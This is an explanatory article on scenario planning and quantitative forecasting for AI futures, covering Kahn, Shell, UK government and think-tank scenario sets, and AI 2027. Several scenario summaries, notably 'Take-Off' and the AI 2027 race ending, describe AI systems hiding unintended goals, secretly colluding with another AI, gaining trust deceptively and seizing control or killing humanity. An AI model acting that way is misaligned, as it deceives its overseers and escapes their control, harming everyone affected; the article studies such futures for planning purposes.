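# Scenario planning for AI futures and open calls for alternative timelines

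## What scenarios and forecasts are, and how AI research came to use both

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how events could unfold, and then work out what they would do in each. A scenario is not a prediction unless its authors present it as one. The American strategist Herman Kahn applied scenario planning to nuclear war in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in business in the 1970s. People who prepare for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use scenarios alongside quantitative forecasts, which give a number, a date or a probability for a defined event so that others can check them later.

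Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions vary, so a date for AGI means little without the definition behind it. The automated coder is a narrower milestone, an AI system that can do the coding work of an AI company's engineers. Forecasters watch for it because automating that work could speed up AI research.

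### One claim in two forms

Take the claim that an automated coder arrives in 2028. Told as a scenario, with details invented here for illustration, it might run like this:

> In March 2028 an AI company gives its newest model the backlog of a forty-person engineering team. By June the engineers have stopped writing code. Instead they choose experiments, which wait in a queue for computing time. A rival company hears of this from a new recruit and cuts short a round of safety tests to catch up. In September a senator asks why the government learned of it from a newspaper.

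The claim can be written as a one-sentence quantitative forecast: there is a 32% probability that an AI company will have an automated coder by 31 December 2028. The forecast needs resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the event has happened. They might require that AI systems wrote and reviewed all the code for a leading company's research over thirty days, that no engineer edited it, and that an outside auditor confirmed both facts. Without such rules, two people could look at the same company in 2029 and disagree about whether the event had happened.

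In the story, computing time replaces programmers as the bottleneck, a competitor reacts by cutting tests, and the government finds out late. A reader can ask whether each step follows from the one before. The forecast omits these steps, but it can be scored against the outcome. Vipul Naik (2014) drew a similar contrast in *Claim*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Quantitative forecasters record predictions and test them against events, while scenario analysts combine "predetermined elements", which all their scenarios share, with critical uncertainties, which are important factors whose course is unknown. The analysts also list early signs of each scenario and look for strategies that work in all of them.

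Forecasters prefer quantities that somebody already measures. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK's Government Office for Science (2026) cites a figure from the evaluation organisation METR of 12 hours for software tasks in February 2026, at a success rate of around 50%. The Office adds that this does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work. A forecast about the time horizon is therefore easy to check, but it does not establish whether the forty engineers will still have work to do.

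In practice, scenarios and forecasts overlap. Scenario planners usually make an ordinary forecast for the near term and split it into separate timelines only at a branch point, which is a particular event or decision. Naik's review *Scenario planning* (2014) points out that grouping events into one scenario is also a conditional forecast, because it implies that if some of the events occur, the others become more likely.

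### Plausible, probable and preferred futures

A future is plausible if someone can give a believable chain of causes that leads to it from the present. Calling a future probable is a stronger claim, because a plausible future can still be unlikely. A preferred future is one that somebody wants. The Government Office for Science lists these three categories along with possible futures, and these three distinguish the three kinds of scenario that AI researchers and governments write.

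An exploratory set consists of several contrasting scenarios that together cover a range of plausible futures, usually without probabilities. For example, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* contains five stories, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It does not assess how likely each story is. It also leaves out any response by the UK government so that officials can try their own policies in each world.

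A best-guess scenario is a single detailed story that follows what its writers think is most likely at each step. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal. A story built from likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detail gives people specific hypotheses to work with, even when any particular one is unlikely.

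A prescriptive scenario describes what its authors think should happen, including how others would respond. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this scenario a recommendation, though one that is "plausible enough to aim for". It also forecasts that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' action.

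Different kinds of scenarios call for different objections. Being unlikely is a flaw in a best-guess scenario but hardly matters in an exploratory set, where it is more serious if all the scenarios share an assumption that could fail. A better objection to a prescriptive scenario is that other governments and companies might not act as the plan requires.

These categories overlap, though. Some guides to scenario planning advise choosing scenarios of roughly equal probability, which requires at least a rough estimate of the odds. By the rule of thumb in Naik's review, a set at 25%, 35% and 40% is acceptable, but one at 1%, 10% and 89% is not. Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* reviews a long dispute among planners over whether to state such estimates openly. The second ending of *AI 2027* is also hard to classify. It was written to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly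 the same premises, yet *AI 2027* says it recommends nothing.

### The most likely year and the median year

People often ask a forecaster for "the year" an event will happen, and that question has at least two answers. The modal year is the single most likely one. The median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here is an invented distribution for the automated coder:

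| Year | Chance it arrives in this period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 20% | 32% |
| 2029 | 16% | 48% |
| 2030 | 12% | 60% |
| 2031 | 9% | 69% |
| 2032 | 6% | 75% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2040, or never | 10% | |

The modal year is 2028, because no other single year has as much as 20%. The median year is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. The distribution is skewed because the event can hardly come much sooner than 2027 but could come much later. Those late possibilities make the median later than the mode without making any one late year likely. A forecaster with these beliefs could reasonably set a story in 2028 while thinking it 68% likely that the year will end without an automated coder.

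*AI 2027* had this problem with its readers. In November 2025, AI Futures Project added a note clarifying that 2027 was the year its authors had considered most likely at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Lifland's interview, the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median had moved later by publication. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August and 2030 in November. The April and August figures are not directly comparable, because the first refers to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up of AI research by AI, and the second to AGI.

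Writing a story step by step can also make its dates too early. Suppose a project has two independent stages, and each takes one year with probability 40%, two years with 30%, three with 20% and four with 10%. A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage finishes the story in two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The chance of a three-year total is 24% and of a four-year total 25%, so the most likely total is four years, twice the length of the story. The gap appears whenever delays are larger or more varied than early finishes, as they tend to be in engineering. A writer who wants the final date to be the most likely one has to work out the distribution of the total, then choose stage lengths that add up to its most likely value.

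### From RAND and Shell to AI

Kahn began writing scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He laid out different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and, as Millett tells it, persuaded the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many possible outcomes, some better than others. No two nuclear-armed powers had fought a nuclear war, so planners had no record to learn from. Kahn's *The Use of Scenarios*, available on the website of Hudson Institute, the think tank he founded, recommends scenarios as artificial "case histories" where real ones are scarce. It also argues that writing out a sequence of events forces analysts to deal with details they could skip in an abstract discussion, and shows them the branching points that depend on critical choices.

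Critics told Kahn that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead people. He answered that nobody used them to predict, and that an unrealistic scenario could still help a discussion. That is a good defence of an exploratory set of scenarios, but not of a best-guess scenario, which is presented as accurate and has to be judged on its accuracy.

A similar practice developed in France at the same time, around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) say in *Living in the Futures*, a history of scenarios at Shell, that the American school came to stress what was probable and the French school what should happen. Shell's planners knew both approaches and chose to focus on what was plausible instead. The three kinds of AI scenario follow this decades-old division.

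Shell turned to scenarios because its forecasts were failing. In 1965 it introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and, in effect, assumed existing trends would continue. That same year it asked Ted Newland to start Long-Term Studies, and he recalled being put in a cubicle and told to think about the future. Pierre Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, was experimenting with Kahn's approach. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an early attempt that combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. These were of little use because they only restated uncertainties managers already knew about.

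Wack made progress by asking which future events were already determined. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can say that the flood will reach the towns downstream within days. In the oil market, demand was growing and spare capacity was running out, so the world would depend on Middle Eastern producers. Wack's team then studied those producers one at a time. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, and a country in that position does better by raising the price than by pumping more. Future supply, which had seemed an open question, began to look like a conflict with a predictable direction. Shell completed its first formal round of scenarios in November 1971. It recommended scenarios across the group in 1973 and then dropped the old planning system.

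The oil crisis came in the autumn of that year, and according to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell's managers were ready for the event, though not for its timing. This success did the most to spread the method, but the evidence that scenario planning produced it is thin. Wack had run the planning team, and Wilkinson and Kupers are a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive. Wilkinson and Kupers also report failures, including that senior managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company nearly closed the operation at least three times. Naik's review adds that companies that take up scenario planning may be the ones that already plan well.

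AI researchers took up scenario planning late. In 2014 Naik, who was studying forecasting under contract for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for scenario analyses of AGI and found none built in the standard way. The closest were works such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discussed what an AGI might be like but said little about the coming years. Naik argued that the field should put most of its effort into scenarios, because expert estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from decades to millennia and surveys would only lend them false precision. A commenter on his post called this a false choice and asked why researchers shouldn't do both.

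Events have since supported the commenter's view. In August 2021 Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like* on a forum. He had meant to continue it to AGI and beyond but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, as he wrote in his forum post announcing *AI 2027*. That sequel presents forecasts with probability distributions alongside the story. It also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-plays in which participants act for companies, governments or AI systems, similar to the war games of Kahn's day. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) considers such role-plays among the most promising tools available but holds that no tool reliably predicts where AI will go.

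Governments and think tanks mostly followed Shell in using scenarios. The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, and replaced it in June 2026 because the technology had advanced so much. The Centre for Future Generations offers another five scenarios in *The future of AI*, ranging from a new "AI winter" of stalled progress to an intelligence explosion. It sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. *Plan A* followed in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explicitly describes it as a "wish list" rather than another prediction.

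*AI 2027* also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This made it an open call, which is a public invitation to submit scenarios, usually with a prize or bounty. An alternative timeline is an entry that rivals a published scenario or branches off from it. Anyone who wants to run an open call has to know how to write a coherent scenario and how to word the invitation so that the entries differ on something that matters. The scenarios then need to be tested against events as their dates pass, and against the policies they are supposed to inform. Planners also need to know which decisions should rely on a numerical forecast instead of a scenario.

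## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

Planners who want an exploratory set of scenarios begin with a decision and a date. The UK's Government Office for Science wanted departments to test their AI policies against the world of 2030. Scenarios set only a few months ahead will barely differ, while those set decades ahead have little evidence to constrain them. The Office gives each of its 2026 scenarios a short outlook to 2040 but warns that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period.

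The next step is to list the critical uncertainties. For its first set of scenarios, built in 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted over 70 experts from industry, academia and government and listed 27 uncertainties. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) groups them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Important factors that are fairly predictable do not belong on this list. The Office put those in the background of every scenario. For example, it expected a few companies to stay at or near the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models).

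Each critical uncertainty becomes an axis, and both ends must be possible by the chosen date. In 2023 the capability axis ran from a system that responds to requests under human oversight to an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. The access axis ran from a few large companies controlling their models to many start-ups and open-source developers running their own.

The Centre for Future Generations defined its uncertainties more precisely, as yes-or-no statements. Automated AI research, for example, counts as achieved once AI agents can make the whole research and development process at least three times faster. Powerful open-weight models exist once anyone can download the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) of a model that took more than 10^27 calculations to train. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but two people using them will usually classify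 a story the same way.

The Centre started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. It dropped public backlash because backlash would mainly stop companies building larger models or make a treaty more likely, and other factors already covered the treaty. In 2026, the Government Office for Science instead gave jobs their own axis. Both choices are reasonable, since a government department may care about unemployment whatever its cause.

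### Combining the axes and removing combinations

Morphological analysis means listing every combination of outcomes and removing those whose outcomes cannot coexist. Five axes with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. The Government Office for Science admitted that limiting each axis to two outcomes was unrealistic, and it restored the detail when it wrote the stories.

The analysts narrow down the 32 possible worlds by comparing two axes at a time, asking whether one end of the first and one end of the second could both be true. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of ends, which makes 40 judgements. Rejecting a combination removes the eight worlds that contain it, because the other three axes could have gone either way. Tests of this kind cut the 32 worlds to 13. Experts then voted on the shortlist to help the Office choose five that were diverse and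 interesting enough.

Separating the impossible combinations from the unlikely ones is harder. Very capable AI and open access don't fit together easily, because few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, but the 2023 set still included a world with both. In 2026 the Government Office for Science published notes on how its uncertainties interact. They describe many such tendencies, some of which could go either way. For example, more capable AI could push countries into an arms race or towards cooperation. An analyst who rejects every unlikely pair will end up with a set of conventional expectations.

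The 2026 update has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows 5^6, or 15,625, combinations. Reading them at one a minute would take 260 hours. Testing pairs of scores for logical consistency still helps, because there are only 375 pairs and rejecting one removes 625 combinations. But many of the remaining combinations would differ from each other by a single point on one uncertainty, and the test can't determine which five a government should read. The Office kept many of its 2023 themes, rewrote every scenario with newer evidence and added one scenario with new themes.

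The Centre for Future Generations had 2^9, or 512, combinations, and it explains why it removed some of them:

- It removed a US–China arms race without automated AI research, because AI would then probably not become a national security priority.
- It removed worlds where one developer is at least a year ahead of all others but the American lead over China is under a year, unless there is an international agreement.
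- It removed worlds with neither automated research nor a reliable way to make AI systems share their developers' goals, because less capable systems make that problem less pressing.
- It removed worlds where powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale.

Applying these four rules strictly leaves 210 of the 512 combinations. The Centre then grouped the remaining combinations by similarity into ten narratives. Much of the reduction therefore came from judging which differences mattered.

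The rule about open-weight models is the most questionable. The Centre left out harmless open models because misuse was more relevant to policy and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it considered them unlikely. But an official deciding whether to restrict open models needs to know what benefits would be lost if the models turned out to be harmless. A set of scenarios is easier to use safely if its creators explain, as the Centre did, which plausible worlds they removed and why.

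The Centre drafted its scenarios year by year, reusing the same opening when two scenarios followed the same course until a particular event. It then showed them to 20 experts without direct ties to industry. Their review changed at least one scenario. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so it wrote both endings.

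### The UK's five scenarios for 2030

The 2026 set has three capability trajectories. AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues at roughly its current pace in two more, and accelerates sharply in one. The Government Office for Science then varies the other uncertainties within each trajectory.

In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current model designs. Companies use AI widely but give it little autonomy, and job losses mostly affect junior and routine roles. "Open Frontier" has the same level of capability, but geopolitical conflict has disrupted the supply of chips. Open-weight models nearly catch up with the best private ones. This makes AI cheap and competitive, but also helps criminals and hostile states attack faster than others can defend.

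In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most tasks that a person working remotely could do. The two scenarios differ in how companies use this ability and who profits from it:

| Uncertainty (scored 1 to 5) | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | 2 | 4 |
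| Global cooperation | 5 | 1 |

In Augmented Growth, laws, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, wages rise, and workers spend the extra money in the rest of the economy. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most of the market and most firms automate whatever they can. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Lower wages reduce consumer spending, which cancels almost all of the growth AI would have brought, while much of the profit goes abroad. An employment ministry that compares the two scenarios can see that it could not predict unemployment from a forecast of AI capability alone.

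In "Take-Off", AI begins to overtake human experts in 2029, and the United States and China neglect safety as they race each other. The leading system has acquired goals that its developers did not intend, hides them, and controls critical infrastructure.

The scores are relative to what the Office thinks is plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI is substantially more capable than in 2026, and a security score of 5 still allows for some malicious use.

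### Leaving out UK policy and probabilities

The Government Office for Science left UK policy out of its 2023 scenarios, which lets officials compare a world with a new British AI law to one without it. This makes the scenarios less realistic, and the Office called it implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030. Leaving out UK policy also made the set gloomier, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would need government action, so the Office included no largely favourable scenario. UK policy is also difficult to exclude completely. In the Augmented Growth scenario, safety standards come from a group of allies that includes the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. A planner using that scenario has to decide how much British diplomacy is already built into it.

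The Office gives no likelihoods either. It argues that scenarios are for situations where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about the decisions that lead to each future.

A scenario can show what a safeguard would do, but a planner with a limited budget also needs a rough probability to decide whether to pay for it. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage, but only in the Take-Off scenario. On those figures alone, it is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 5% chance of happening.

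When scenarios come without probabilities, people tend to supply their own. The Government Office for Science reports that when the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it treated high AI capability as a baseline and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may have been a good choice, but it meant the department did not test its plans against slow progress. The Office's own findings also include an expectation that a few companies will keep dominating frontier AI, which suggests that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, is less likely.

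### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios and their numbers

When the Centre for Future Generations presented its finished scenarios, it reduced its nine factors to two axes: whether automated research speeds up AI progress or progress stays gradual, and whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full stories, says that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

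There are five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | Main development | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A shortage of good training data stalls progress | Useful, widely available AI; or a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | An economy run by AI agents; or companies too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed development; or an unstable pause |
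| Arms Race | State-backed projects compete | War; or a lasting standoff |
| Take-off | AI research becomes fully automated | Rapid progress that benefits people; or loss of control |

The UK scenarios mostly describe the world in 2030, while the Centre's show how one sequence of events can split. Plateau branches at a very large training run in 2027. If the run brings only modest gains, investors pull out and AI becomes an ordinary, useful technology. If it works, rivals copy the method, someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, and automated hacking spreads. The second ending is an odd example of a plateau because it depends on a breakthrough, so only the first suits a planner who wants to prepare for lasting stagnation.

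The Centre for Future Generations also quantified its scenarios, for example by estimating the largest amount of computing used to train a model each year, starting from 4.6 × 10^26 calculations in 2024. This amount initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Take-off. If these rates stayed constant, the 2024 figure would multiply by about 98 in Plateau and 525 in Take-off by 2029. Take-off would then reach about 2.4 × 10^29 calculations, more than the 10^29 that the research organisation Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The Centre therefore slows growth over time in every scenario, most sharply in Plateau, and adjusts it for events such as an invasion of Taiwan.

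The other series uses RE-Bench, which tests AI systems on seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting solution to a task, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The Centre starts at 0.75 for 2024 and adds about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in scenarios with gradual progress and 0.2 to 0.25 in those with fast progress. It calls these figures illustrative and tells readers to compare the trends instead of relying on any single value.

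The numbers show how much faster one scenario is than another, but they leave out some of the most important differences. The two endings of Take-off have identical RE-Bench scores from 2029 onwards, even though people keep control of AI in one and lose it in the other.

### When a two-by-two grid is enough

A simpler method is to choose two uncertainties, take two extremes of each, and write one scenario for each of the four combinations. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes this as common practice in scenario workshops, where participants often choose the two factors they find most uncertain.

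Consider an invented example, a college deciding how many programming students to admit for graduation in 2030. It might first choose "how well AI can code" and "how many junior programmers firms hire". These are a poor pair, because better AI may itself reduce hiring, and hiring is close to what the college is trying to work out. A better second axis is the total demand for software, which could stay flat or grow:

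| | Demand for software stays flat | Demand for software grows |
|---|---|---|
| **AI needs close supervision** | Hiring stays much as it is | Firms run short of programmers |
| **AI codes with little help** | Few junior jobs remain | Some jobs disappear, while others open up in directing and checking AI |

The last scenario is the most useful because the two factors push hiring in opposite directions. The college might respond by teaching more software design and testing, which would also help in the other three scenarios.

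Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI governance scenarios, considers a small number of scenarios appropriate when planning for one organisation or policy area. Sometimes one factor is enough. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has planned around how difficult it will be to make AI safe, with an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic scenario. Adding three possible arrival times for AGI would make nine scenarios, which a person can still examine one by one. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for this approach at four to six factors, depending on how many values each can take.

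Beyond that limit, researchers have to simplify. In a study of EU competition law that Convergence Analysis reviews, Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations and mostly examined one factor at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when factors combine. For example, AGI in five years may seem worse than AGI in twenty when timing is considered alone, but it could be better if making AGI safe turns out to be easy. Kilian and colleagues, who had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations, surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of the answers. This method considers the factors together, but, as Convergence Analysis points out, the results predict the future only as well as the experts do.

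A two-by-two grid of scenarios is enough when two factors account for most of the difference between good and bad choices and neither largely determines the other. It is too small for a national government, which has to think about jobs, security and foreign policy at once.

### How a set goes wrong

The axes used to build scenarios often move together. The Government Office for Science says they should be independent, but admits that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider use. The two scenarios with slow progress score 1 and 3 for adoption, and the rest score 4 or 5. As a result, no scenario has extremely capable AI that most organisations don't use because of laws, costs or public distrust, though the Office accepts that this could happen. Anyone planning for schools or hospitals might want to add that scenario.

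Splitting an axis can make new scenarios possible. In 2023, the axis for AI use also covered AI's effects on jobs. Reviewers objected, and the Office separated the two in 2026. The Augmented Growth scenario depends on that change because it combines high adoption with low labour displacement, which could not be shown on a single axis.

The update also lost a useful contrast. In 2023, the Government Office for Science had two worlds with the highest capability score, one with open access and a safety score of 1, and the other with tightly controlled access and a safety score of 4. The 2026 set merges them into Take-Off, which scores 1 for security. Officials can no longer use the set to ask what would happen if AI outperformed experts and stayed reasonably secure. Mass unemployment and concentrated power could still be serious problems in that world, and they would be easier to study without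 a hostile AI system in the same scenario.

A comfortable middle scenario causes a different problem. If a set runs from slow through medium to fast, readers may treat the middle as the forecast and the others as remote possibilities. The Office encourages this by describing its middle trajectory as a continuation of current trends. Augmented Growth, which is on that trajectory, also has an economic boom, stable unemployment and the highest scores for security and cooperation. The Office added it to balance risks with opportunities, a reasonable correction to the 2023 set. Planners should read Augmented Growth alongside Transformation Economy, which makes it less misleading because the same rate of AI progress produces a much worse result there.

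AI progress can also overtake the whole range of scenarios. In 2023, the low end of the capability axis for 2030 was a system that could only respond to requests. That was out of date four years early, because by June 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing AI agents that plan and complete long tasks with little human help. The Office replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn", explaining that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It also lowered the capability score of the scenario that became "Open Frontier" from 3 to 1, because that scenario now represented a slowdown. Slow publication made the problem worse, because the Office had prepared the first set quickly for a summit in November 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025.

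The new low end could become outdated too. On the slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. If the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 doubled every seven months, a rate the Office cites, it would reach 48 hours, or six working days, by about April 2027. That figure covers only software tasks, but it suggests the Office should check the low end well before 2030. The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario already looks dated. In it, progress levels off by late 2026 while general-purpose agents still struggle with long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the Office's account of that year.

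A set of scenarios can cover too narrow a range from the start. No scenario in the 2023 set scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, so officials could not test a policy in a world where countries worked together closely. In 2026, the Augmented Growth scenario filled that gap with a score of 5. Putting all the scores in one table quickly shows which values are missing.

### Generating a set by algorithm

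A workshop has time for only a few factors and stories, and its participants may favour familiar futures. Abdelwahed and colleagues try to avoid both problems with Polyscene, a program that generates scenarios automatically. An analyst lists the actors, their goals, the possible events, and each event's preconditions and effects. The analyst also sets a maximum number of events, and the program searches for every outcome possible within that limit and returns one chain of events for each.

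A simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis illustrates the method. War breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil producers impose an embargo. Under one rule, an embargo can continue only while the producers act together. The program checks this rule at every step, so it rejects a story in which the producers split up but the embargo continues. Morphological analysis can reject an inconsistent final state, but it does not produce the sequence of events that leads to a consistent one.

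To test Polyscene, Abdelwahed and colleagues described relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could be at war or not, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, combinations. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight scenarios, which together put five of the 15 pairs at war. Three wars had broken out among these countries by the start of 2026, and each was how one of the scenarios ended. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

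These results are promising, but the researchers already knew what had happened when they published them. Although the starting data came from 2021, hindsight could have influenced which countries, events and rules they included. A stronger test would be to publish a set of scenarios now and check it in five years.

Neither test was about AI, where the rules would be much harder to write. Historians broadly agree on how an oil embargo works, but researchers disagree about whether automating AI research would cause a sudden acceleration. Someone would have to put an answer into the program before it could generate anything. The program could still be useful for finding combinations that a workshop overlooked, especially since an analyst can run it again whenever conditions change.

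## Writing one detailed timeline

Writing a best-guess scenario means putting all the effort into a single course of events. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work. He had written *What 2026 Looks Like* alone, working half time for about two months. Both figures come from Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction*, a podcast interview about how the team worked.

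The team started at the end of 2024 and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until it reached an ending. Then it threw the draft away and began again. The website implies that this happened once, while the introduction to the print version says that AI Futures Project did it "many times". Starting over is useful because a writer who has already drafted the events of 2027 knows which details of 2025 will matter later.

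When the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, it paused the writing to play war games and took ideas from them. In December 2024 it finished the draft that became *AI 2027* and sent it out for comment. More than 100 people replied. The team also consulted experts, including think-tank staff and congressional aides in Washington. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In an early draft, California's AI safety bill SB 1047 became law. When that didn't happen, the team switched to a future with no meaningful regulation.

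The team wrote the first ending by following what seemed most plausible, without aiming for any particular result. For the second, it returned to the same branch point and asked what would most likely leave people in control. AI Futures Project wrote in a note that this was harder, because the writers needed a good outcome from a difficult starting position. The second ending is therefore the most likely route to an outcome chosen in advance, and readers shouldn't treat the two endings as equally probable.

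### The story and its numbers

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain trains AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. China is short of chips and gathers its best researchers around a company called DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 has goals that OpenBrain did not intend and plans to build a successor that shares them. Safety researchers find signs of this, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with DeepCent two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the government's trust and makes a secret bargain with China's AI, and in 2030 their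 joint successor kills humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut down Agent-4 and build systems whose reasoning they can read, and America and China agree on a treaty in 2028. People survive and grow rich, though a small committee holds power over the AI systems.

The passage about March 2027 shows how much calculation went into the timeline. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

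The supply of computing power comes first. In late 2025 AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, a type of AI chip. Elsewhere its notes assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second and that a company gets 40% of that in practice. Together the chips would perform 10^21 calculations a second, or about 1.3 × 10^28 in 150 days. This fits the story's claim that OpenBrain could soon train a model with 10^28 calculations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4 needed. (The story rounds this up to a thousand.)

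By March 2027, OpenBrain can run the 200,000 copies on 6% of its computing power. According to another note, each superhuman coder uses about eight copies, which on a plain reading makes 25,000 coders, not 50,000. The mismatch hardly affects the plot, but readers can find it only because the story includes numbers.

The research speed-up has an exact meaning. A speed-up of 1.5 means that one week of work with AI produces as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. AI Futures Project attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power, which continues at its usual pace. If algorithmic research goes *m* times as fast, AI progress as a whole goes about (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast:

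| Date in the story | Most advanced system | Speed-up in algorithms | Resulting speed-up overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

The speed-up also makes a short lead more valuable. In August 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 25 times as fast as normal, and DeepCent is two months behind. Two months at that rate equals 50 months of ordinary progress, which is why OpenBrain's leaders are so reluctant to stop.

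Five supplements explain the estimates for computing power, timelines, takeoff (how quickly AI improves once it automates coding), AI goals and security. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that many readers missed the supplements, and that they turn a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. The takeoff supplement, for example, estimates how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortens the time according to how much AI would help. With this speedup, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December in the story.

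The supplements let readers find the assumption they disagree with, but they still rely on guesses. AI Futures Project describes the fourfold speed-up as an "uncertain best guess", and critics have attacked the model behind the timelines supplement in particular.

### What happens next, and who wants it to?

A writer can test each step of a timeline by asking what happens next and whether every actor is following its incentives. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies both questions to policy proposals. For example, the advice that America should "win the race" to AGI leaves open what happens after it wins. America might bomb its rival, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until Chinese AGIs arrive, and a scenario writer has to choose. The article also warns that proposals often depend on somebody ignoring their own incentives for no apparent reason.

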